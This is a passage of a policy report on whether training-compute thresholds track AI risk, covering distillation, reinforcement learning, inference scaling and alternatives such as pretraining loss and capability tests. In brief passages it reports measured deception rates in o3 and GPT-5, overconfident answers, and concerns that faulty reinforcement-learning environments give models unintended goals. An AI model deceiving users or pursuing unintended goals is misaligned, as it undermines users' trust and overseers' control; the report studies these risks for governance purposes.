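The EU and US thresholds could move in opposite directions, since the European Commission can raise or lower its figure while the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. If the EU lowered its threshold to 2 × 10^24 operations and the United States raised its own to 2 × 10^26, the gap would widen from tenfold to a hundredfold, or from 15 to 31 months of algorithmic progress.

Regulators with different thresholds can still compare training compute totals, provided they follow the same counting rules. The totals would stop being comparable if countries adjusted them for algorithmic efficiency using different factors. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be reported as 1.5 × 10^26 in a country that used a factor of three and as 3 × 10^26 in one that used a factor of six. Governments that want a shared measure would do better to exchange unadjusted totals and training dates, and let each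 regulator apply its own threshold or efficiency factor.

Governments that agreed on a common cap for training compute would also need to agree, when they signed, on a timetable for lowering it or on who would decide to lower it. If they set the cap at 10^26 FLOP and left it there, a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would let effective compute under the cap grow 36-fold in two years. Without that agreement, the first country to tighten its limit would restrain its own developers while developers elsewhere kept the old limit.

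## How distillation, fine-tuning and inference add capability the count misses

A developer can make a model much more capable after the most compute-intensive part of its training is over. It can train the model on answers from a stronger one, put it through a fairly short stage of reinforcement learning, or let it work longer on each question. The first two usually add little to the model's training compute, and the third adds none.

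The count leaves out the operations used to train the teacher model in distillation and to run inference when customers use a model. In other cases it includes every operation, but those operations improve the model far more than the same number would in pretraining. A better counting rule could add the missing operations, but it could adjust for the more productive ones only if somebody first judged how productive they were.

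| Process | What the count includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The student's training and, in the EU, the writing of private training data | The teacher's own training |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Nearly all the operations | In the EU, the training of a reward model |
| Inference | In the EU, inference that produces private training data | All answers to users |

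A training threshold is effective only if models trainable below it "remain non-dangerous", as *The Closing Window* puts it. Distillation, fine-tuning and inference each make that harder to assume.

### Training on a teacher's answers

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the good ones token by token. This works much like pretraining on ordinary text, but the text is better suited to the purpose. Few web pages show every step in solving a hard problem, but a good teacher can write millions of solutions that do.

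A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers with few chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, training on them once took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

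Counting the teacher's work in writing the answers hardly changes the picture. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 8 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than 1 per cent of the EU threshold and less than 0.1 per cent of the American one. A student with 30 billion parameters would need another 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train on all of it once. But if the teacher's developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 450 times as much as writing the answers. The European Commission's rule on synthetic data therefore captures only the cheap part of what the teacher contributes.

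Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total would make the count too high. It would add the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether the student had learned from 5,000 answers or 50 million.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a smaller model can gain from distillation. Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 took 5,000 chip-hours on H800s, or about $10,000 at the rental price assumed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed, they performed less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek also used such data to distil R1 into smaller open models. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. R1 scored 79.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent.

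The student also did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. A model of that size apparently had trouble finding good reasoning methods by itself but could learn them from examples.

But a competition score measures a narrow set of skills, and the student model may have come much closer to R1 in mathematics than in other subjects. According to AsiaOne, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. DeepSeek also concluded that further progress might require stronger base models.

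### Training on a teacher's probabilities

A written answer gives the student one token to imitate at each step. The teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a developer with access to those probabilities can also train the student on them. The student then learns which alternatives were nearly as good and which were bad mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a common version in which the student writes the answers. The teacher reads them and calculates its own probabilities at each step, and the software then adjusts the student to reduce

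gap = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a plus sign a probability of 0.6, a minus sign 0.2 and everything else 0.2, while the teacher's figures are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The gap is about 0.55, and it would be zero if the two agreed. Training makes the minus sign more likely and the plus sign less so. In practice, the software compares only the tokens that the student considers most likely.

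The student thus gets token-by-token correction of its own mistakes, while reinforcement learning often gives it a single score for a whole attempt.

This version also takes little compute. In one experiment in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), the teacher is a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and the larger of the two students has 4 billion parameters. For each token, this student uses about 8 × 10^9 operations to write it, the teacher uses about 6 × 10^9 to assess it, and the training step uses about 2.4 × 10^10. A billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or four millionths of the EU threshold.

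The teacher can be weaker than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes a method that compares a small teacher's probabilities before and after its reinforcement learning, and trains a larger student on the difference. If the method works well for very large models, a developer could do the reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one. The large model's compute total would then include the transfer but not the small model's reinforcement learning.

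### The dispute between the United States and China

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

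They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data. That may be a fair criticism of the price, but the omission barely affects the operation count. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $5.6 million pays for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek had taken 10 billion tokens from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, generating them would have used 8 × 10^21 FLOP, adding 0.2 per cent to V3's total. Even a very large distillation campaign would barely change a training compute figure.

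The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original R1, so it can have contributed only to later versions.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes prominent American developers building products on open Chinese models.

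Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training compute totals could not settle the question even if every company published them, because a model that learned mostly from another model could have the same total as one that gained mostly from its developer's own improvements.

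### A distillation clause that New York removed

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered models above its compute and cost thresholds. It also covered any model that a developer made by distilling one of those models, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

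Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that repealed and replaced the whole article, including the distillation clause. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". California's law has no distillation clause either.

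Even the original clause would have missed many distilled models. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, its $5 million threshold would pay for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than it takes to fine-tune an existing small model on a teacher's answers. The definition left unclear whether the student's earlier pretraining also counted toward the threshold. A student that had learned only its teacher's skill at biology might not have met the requirement for "similar or equivalent" capabilities, and the definition excluded any student larger than its teacher. The clause also required the teacher to be a frontier model, which R1 was not, because its training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP.

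But the clause accounted for the fact that a model's origin can matter more than its operation count, and no threshold now in force does. Ansari found a lack of independent checks, and this lack extends to whether a developer used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

### Small amounts of reinforcement learning with large effects

The count does include most of the operations in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they can have a disproportionate effect.

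DeepSeek made R1 from V3, whose training was priced at $5.6 million. R1's three listed stages took 147,000 H800-hours and cost $294,000. These were training an experimental model called R1-Zero (101,000 hours), creating fine-tuning data (5,000) and training the final R1 (41,000). At 40 per cent utilisation, the three stages used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 per cent of V3's training compute.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
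|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| C-SimpleQA, factual questions in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |

Another 5 per cent of pretraining would have barely improved the model. If a tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor, a 5 per cent increase removes about half of one per cent of it. The gains from reinforcement learning were greatest in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check answers, but the score for factual questions in Chinese fell. DeepSeek attributed the modest gain in software engineering partly to having little training data for it.

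R1-Zero is a cleaner test because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which summarises DeepSeek's paper, reports that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

Reinforcement learning took only 2 × 10^23 operations, and it worked so well partly because V3 had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. The same stage would have done much less for a weak model. Pretraining used most of the operations and built up the ability that reinforcement learning then made usable. Even so, a regulator who counted total operations would find almost no difference between V3 and R1, though their abilities were very different. Both were below half the EU threshold, and R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics.

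### How large post-training has become

Post-training runs have grown since R1. The training of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in October 2026, included $2.6 million of reinforcement learning, almost nine times the cost of R1's post-training. The technical paper *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model's score on a software engineering test improved as spending increased. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $2.6 million would pay for 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The actual compute was probably lower, because chips tend to achieve lower utilisation when a model is generating text than when it is training.

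The paper also reports that the model's attempts at tasks used 43.8 per cent of this stage's compute, the training steps 43.5 per cent, and the grading of the attempts 12.7 per cent. A rule that counted only the operations that update parameters would therefore miss more than half of the stage's compute. The main threshold rules are broader than that, but even the Commission's detailed guidance does not mention the grader's operations.

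Nobody outside the companies knows what share of a leading model's compute now goes to post-training. R1's published hours suggest about 5 per cent of the total, although Erben and colleagues had put it at about 20 per cent. Other researchers have studied what share would be best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model of training, that the best share rises and then falls as the total budget grows, while pretraining always gets the most.

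The first of these studies covered budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP, which is 100,000 times below the American threshold, so neither result is much evidence about frontier models. Both are still a reason not to assume that the share will keep rising. If it did, the count would become a somewhat better guide, because a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would no longer have almost the same count as one that used none.

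Another approach is to limit post-training separately. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. One would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and another would also regulate post-training compute. R1's post-training would have been twice the 10^23 limit. A separate limit makes sense for models that already exist, because a treaty can't undo their pretraining. But the limit would still have missed most distillation into small models. Checking compliance would also be far more intrusive, since 10^23 FLOP is about 70,000 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, or less than a month on 100 of them.

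Many companies other than the original developer can afford fine-tuning on this scale. If an outside company had turned V3 into R1, the 5 per cent it added to the training compute would have been well below the one-third that normally makes a modifier a provider in the EU.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the parameters, but the finished model's performance still depends on how much computation it uses for each question. A language model performs roughly the same number of operations for every token, so if it has to answer at once, it can use only a few tokens' worth of computation. Writing out its reasoning first lets it break the problem into steps, check them and go back when one is wrong. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in its model's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as frequent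 during reinforcement learning.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning appears only when the model runs for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training needed to make longer reasoning useful can be very small. The training count includes that small stage, but not the additional inference the model needs to produce better answers.

A user can also run the same model many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

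1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts were independent. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. Repeated attempts suit tasks such as programming, where tests can show whether the code works.

Where no such check exists, the user can take the most common answer. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised the AIME score of R1's 32-billion-parameter student from 72.6 to 83.3 per cent without adding to its training compute. That is higher than R1 scored with single attempts. R1-Zero improved from 71.0 to 86.7 per cent. If each of the student's attempts ran to 10,000 tokens, the 64 attempts at one problem used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is less than two minutes of an H100's time at 40 per cent utilisation.

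However, voting doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong, because further attempts only confirm it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that many techniques of this kind reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and he regards this as the main restraint on them. But he also reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, and the chart shows no plateau over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. An increase that large would raise the cost of answering a question from 10 cents to $1,000, which is a lot to spend on homework but very little to spend on a serious cyberattack.

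*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or make repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the reduction in training compute will differ between tasks. Extra inference is unlikely to help much with a question that depends on a fact the model never learned.

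### Why no threshold counts inference

The main practical advantage of training compute is that a developer knows the figure before the training run. Inference compute lacks this advantage because the developer cannot know in advance how long customers will let the model reason, and may never find out if it publishes the model's parameters.

It is also unclear which inference a law should count. The total across all users mostly measures popularity. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processed 10 trillion tokens a day would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP daily and pass 10^25 within a week, even if people used it only for help with emails. The compute spent on a single task is more relevant to capability, but someone would have to monitor individual requests to enforce a limit on it. *Beyond Training* points out that such monitoring affects users' privacy far more directly than checking a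 training run does.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining the two quantities by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If a and b were equal, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference with ten times as much inference. If b were half of a, it would need a hundred times as much. The paper calls the measure imperfect. One clear weakness as a legal test is that a model's score would change whenever a user changed how long it should reason. Two countries would also have to agree on the weights a and b, as well as on the count.

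Ord suggests keeping a training threshold, at 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and adding a lower one, at perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to use large amounts of inference. R1 would fall under the lower threshold. Unlike a direct count of inference, this test uses facts the developer knows before release. But training models to reason at length is now so common that the lower threshold would probably cover most new models above 10^24, including those of many small companies.

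### Chips and teachers as remaining limits

Large-scale inference, like training, needs chips. Running a million hard problems a day through the model distilled from R1, with 64 attempts at each, would occupy about 1,200 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A regulator that could see who owned or rented large clusters might notice this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that AI uses about four times as many operations for inference as for training, so much of the world's AI computing already happens in data centres that serve models to customers. Controls on chips can therefore restrict the mass use of a model even when its training compute was low.

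How useful a chip registry is depends on how much hardware the misuse requires. Running thousands of automated hackers at once would take a lot of hardware, so a registry is useful there. But it is nearly useless against someone who wants one good answer about a pathogen, because they might need only a single chip for an afternoon.

A similar reply applies to distillation. Students generally learn from stronger models, and if the strongest models remain above the threshold, their developers still have to test them and reduce their risks. Developers would then probably find a dangerous ability in the teacher before it spread to students. They can also watch for suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, as the US agencies advise. The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student learns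 less.

This argument is strong when the teacher is above the threshold and its developer controls access to it. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can generate answers on their own machines without the developer knowing. Some of the strongest teachers may also be below the threshold, since Anthropic trained several of its frontier models of 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. R1 was already both open and below the threshold in January 2025. It took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including V3's training, and DeepSeek used it to teach a family of smaller models.

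## How well compute tracks risk, compared with other measures

Regulators who use training compute to find dangerous models rely on three links between compute and harm. More compute generally makes a model more capable. A more capable model is more likely to have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Whether those abilities lead to harm depends on who can use the model and on the safeguards around it.

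Errors accumulate along the chain. If the errors at each link are independent, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the three separate correlations:

r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

If, to take an invented figure, each of the three links between compute and harm had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, the product would be only 0.51. Compute would then account for about a quarter of the variation in harm. Somebody can therefore accept every link and still doubt that compute is a good guide to risk.

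### From compute to general capability

Ho and colleagues built a benchmark scale on which the best models gain about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With the training method held fixed, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds therefore equals about eight months of progress at the frontier. Compute can separate models of the same age when their training compute differs by several powers of ten, but it ranks them poorly when the difference is less than tenfold.

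Reasoning models are the clearest cases of models with similar training compute but different capability. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more training compute. Scores rose from 48 per cent for GPT-4o to 77 per cent for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 and R1 fit the same pattern.

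A larger model can also be less capable than a smaller one. GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier models, and it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), which reports figures from Kaplan's December article. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

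Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public version of the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the acceleration may be partly an artefact, because researchers choose benchmarks in response to what current models can do. It also compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale.

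Compute is still relevant to capability. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Anthropic's models may fit that expectation. In a comment under backslashN's post, Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement is compatible with its Mythos and Fable models having been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were trained with less.

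### From general capability to dangerous abilities

A general score averages many abilities, but a danger usually comes from one. That ability often improves as the score rises, but it is hard to predict when it will become dangerous. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity, another name for its pretraining loss, was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when it falls to around 0.68 to 0.70. But the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who wanted to set a compute threshold just below the level where a dangerous ability appears would have the same difficulty.

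Narrow biological models weaken this link further. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences and cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the architecture formula gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 2 per cent of the American threshold. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used smaller models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Still, somebody could train a less careful model with as little compute.

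Lowering the general threshold would not solve this problem, because the laws that use it apply to broadly capable models. Biden's order would have covered the largest version of Evo 2 through its separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological data. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and leave them partly to other kinds of regulation.

### From dangerous abilities to harm

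When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, even after 5,000 hours of adversarial testing. OpenAI released GPT-5 to all users with extra safeguards, including software that constantly checks for dangerous content and monitors the model's reasoning. If OpenAI had published the parameters instead, the training compute would have been the same, but anyone with enough chips could have run the model without those safeguards.

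A more capable model can also behave better. In conversations representative of ChatGPT's use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5 with reasoning. When testers removed the images from questions about images, o3 answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. These figures cover only unintended behaviour, and the risk of deliberate misuse may have risen over the same period.

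Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. For instance, an intruder could steal it, or it could malfunction while the company's own staff are using it. Risk also depends on conditions outside the company, such as the number and skill of malicious actors and how well society can cope with attacks (Heim and Koessler). These conditions vary between countries, so the same model could pose more risk in one than in another.

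### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

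In a reply the same year, Heim and Koessler argued that Hooker had identified some relevant problems but misunderstood the purpose of compute thresholds, which they want to use only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold might have to take precautions from the start, but could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues advises against using compute alone and recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. It describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer or on the model's cost, properties or impact. A threshold for cyberattack risk might depend on whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, while one for society's dependence on AI might depend on the number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives extra scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly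 users. The report also recommends that governments be able to replace a metric that no longer works, not only to adjust the threshold.

All three papers agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. They disagree about whether such a threshold is useful as a crude filter in the meantime.

Results since 2024 support Hooker's view that compute quickly weakens as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, although they knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model at the EU threshold would perform like one at twice the American threshold. Epoch AI later reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every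 three to five months, fast enough to overtake pretraining within a year if that growth had continued. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes two tools that regulators stand to lose. While pretraining drove progress, they could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and use scaling laws to estimate how capable the next model would be.

Heim and Koessler are still right that a first filter has to use something regulators can measure early. But their defence depends on later tests to correct the filter's mistakes. Testing can clear a harmless model that the filter selects, but no rule requires anyone to test a dangerous model that it misses. Anthropic's low compute totals suggest that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses many frontier models. Compute therefore works better as a first filter if the threshold is low and regulators have another way to select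 models. California has neither, while the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and lets the Commission designate models below it.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the most developed alternative to compute as a shared measure. To calculate it, a developer gives the pretrained model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each correct next token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(p)

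Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent.

Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or a better pretraining method, so a limit on loss would not need adjusting for algorithmic progress in pretraining. A member of METR's staff, quoted by Mowshowitz, considered loss a better direction than compute alone for this reason. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI has acknowledged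 that it uses a small amount of test text.

Loss is also easy to monitor during training, so a developer could stop before crossing a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

Test loss does much worse on comparability. OpenAI tests its models on text from its own codebase, Anthropic uses different data, and predicting computer code is not the same task as predicting a novel. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.05. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 210 and the first model's is 225. Kaplan therefore treats only the shapes of the two companies' curves as comparable.

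Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for measuring models' loss. Models split text into tokens differently, but measuring loss per character or over the whole passage would correct for most of that difference. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the text could score well by memorising it. Governments would also have to agree on what the text contained, because a test mostly in English would probably favour American developers, and one mostly in Chinese their Chinese rivals.

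Loss is harder to verify than compute because a developer can raise a model's loss without making the model much weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might involve unusual training data or a different training objective. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

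Kaplan's most serious objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Capability also varied among Anthropic models with nearly equal losses, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

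A limit on loss alone could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and that evidence suggests faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

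They still support Pachocki's proposal as a start, because it would slow development for a time and developers could add limits on post-training later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Progress could then speed up suddenly if somebody stole the methods or a company abandoned the agreement. Pachocki also did not say who would decide whether a laboratory had crossed the limit, and an agreement between competitors would need an outsider to do that.

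### The size of the developer

Laws can select which companies to regulate instead of measuring each model. Epoch AI suggests this partly because a rule for organisations does not have to define every kind of training compute. Brundage and colleagues give a stronger reason, which is that risk comes from a company's computing systems, security and management as well as its models, and examining one model at a time can miss how these interact. Weak security, for example, can expose any of a company's models to theft.

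Revenue and spending are known before training begins, and auditors already check them under established accounting standards. Both are better defined and easier to verify than compute. But spending on AI development is not a standard line in company accounts, so a firm could record the same engineers' salaries under research or under customer service. Comparing spending across countries is even harder, because $1 billion pays for more researchers where salaries are lower.

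The FRONTIER Act places a company in its upper tiers only if it meets both a revenue condition and a spending condition. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it sold anything and still escape the strictest tier. King would let either condition be enough. That change would cover such a company if it had trained a frontier model, but the bill would still use 10^26 FLOP to decide whether it had.

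A company's size is only loosely related to how dangerous its AI is. A large company may use AI only to recommend films, while a small one may train a biological model that poses serious risks. Financial tests are therefore better at identifying companies that can afford safety work than those that need to do it.

### Capability tests

Tests of the finished model capture what training compute leaves out, including the effects of distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They can also target a particular danger. But the results depend on how testers run the model. Epoch AI shows that o3 scores much higher with tools than without, at the same training compute. Two countries would therefore need to agree on the questions, tools, number of attempts and inference budget.

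Scores also have margins of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A legal limit of 155 would fall inside that interval. The interval is also wider than the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Tests for specific dangers can be inconclusive too, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.

### How a company divides its compute

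In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how it allocates compute, which are meant to show where a company is concentrating its efforts and how that changes. The figures are a snapshot, and Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's argument that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

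This measures what a company is working on. It would reveal a shift from serving customers to developing stronger models, which a list of training totals could miss if most of the new work consisted of experiments. It could not be used to determine how dangerous a particular model was or whether it needed safeguards.

The published shares would also need to come with totals, because a company that uses 60 per cent of its 100,000 chips for capability research devotes far less computing to it than one that uses 30 per cent of a million. To be comparable, countries would have to use the same categories of work.

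| Measure | Known before training? | Definition and comparability | Verification | Relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Needs one counting rule | Large errors detectable now | Indirect, and weaker as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Needs a shared, secret test text | Needs access to model, code and data | Includes better pretraining, misses later training |
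| Developer size | Yes | Mostly standard, but distorted by prices and company structure | Existing financial audits | Loose |
| Capability tests | No | Needs the same tests, tools and budget | Outsiders can repeat them if given access | Closest of the five |
| Compute allocation | Yes, for the company as a whole | Needs common categories and totals | Audits of job records | Concerns research effort, not a particular model |

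### Combining measures across borders

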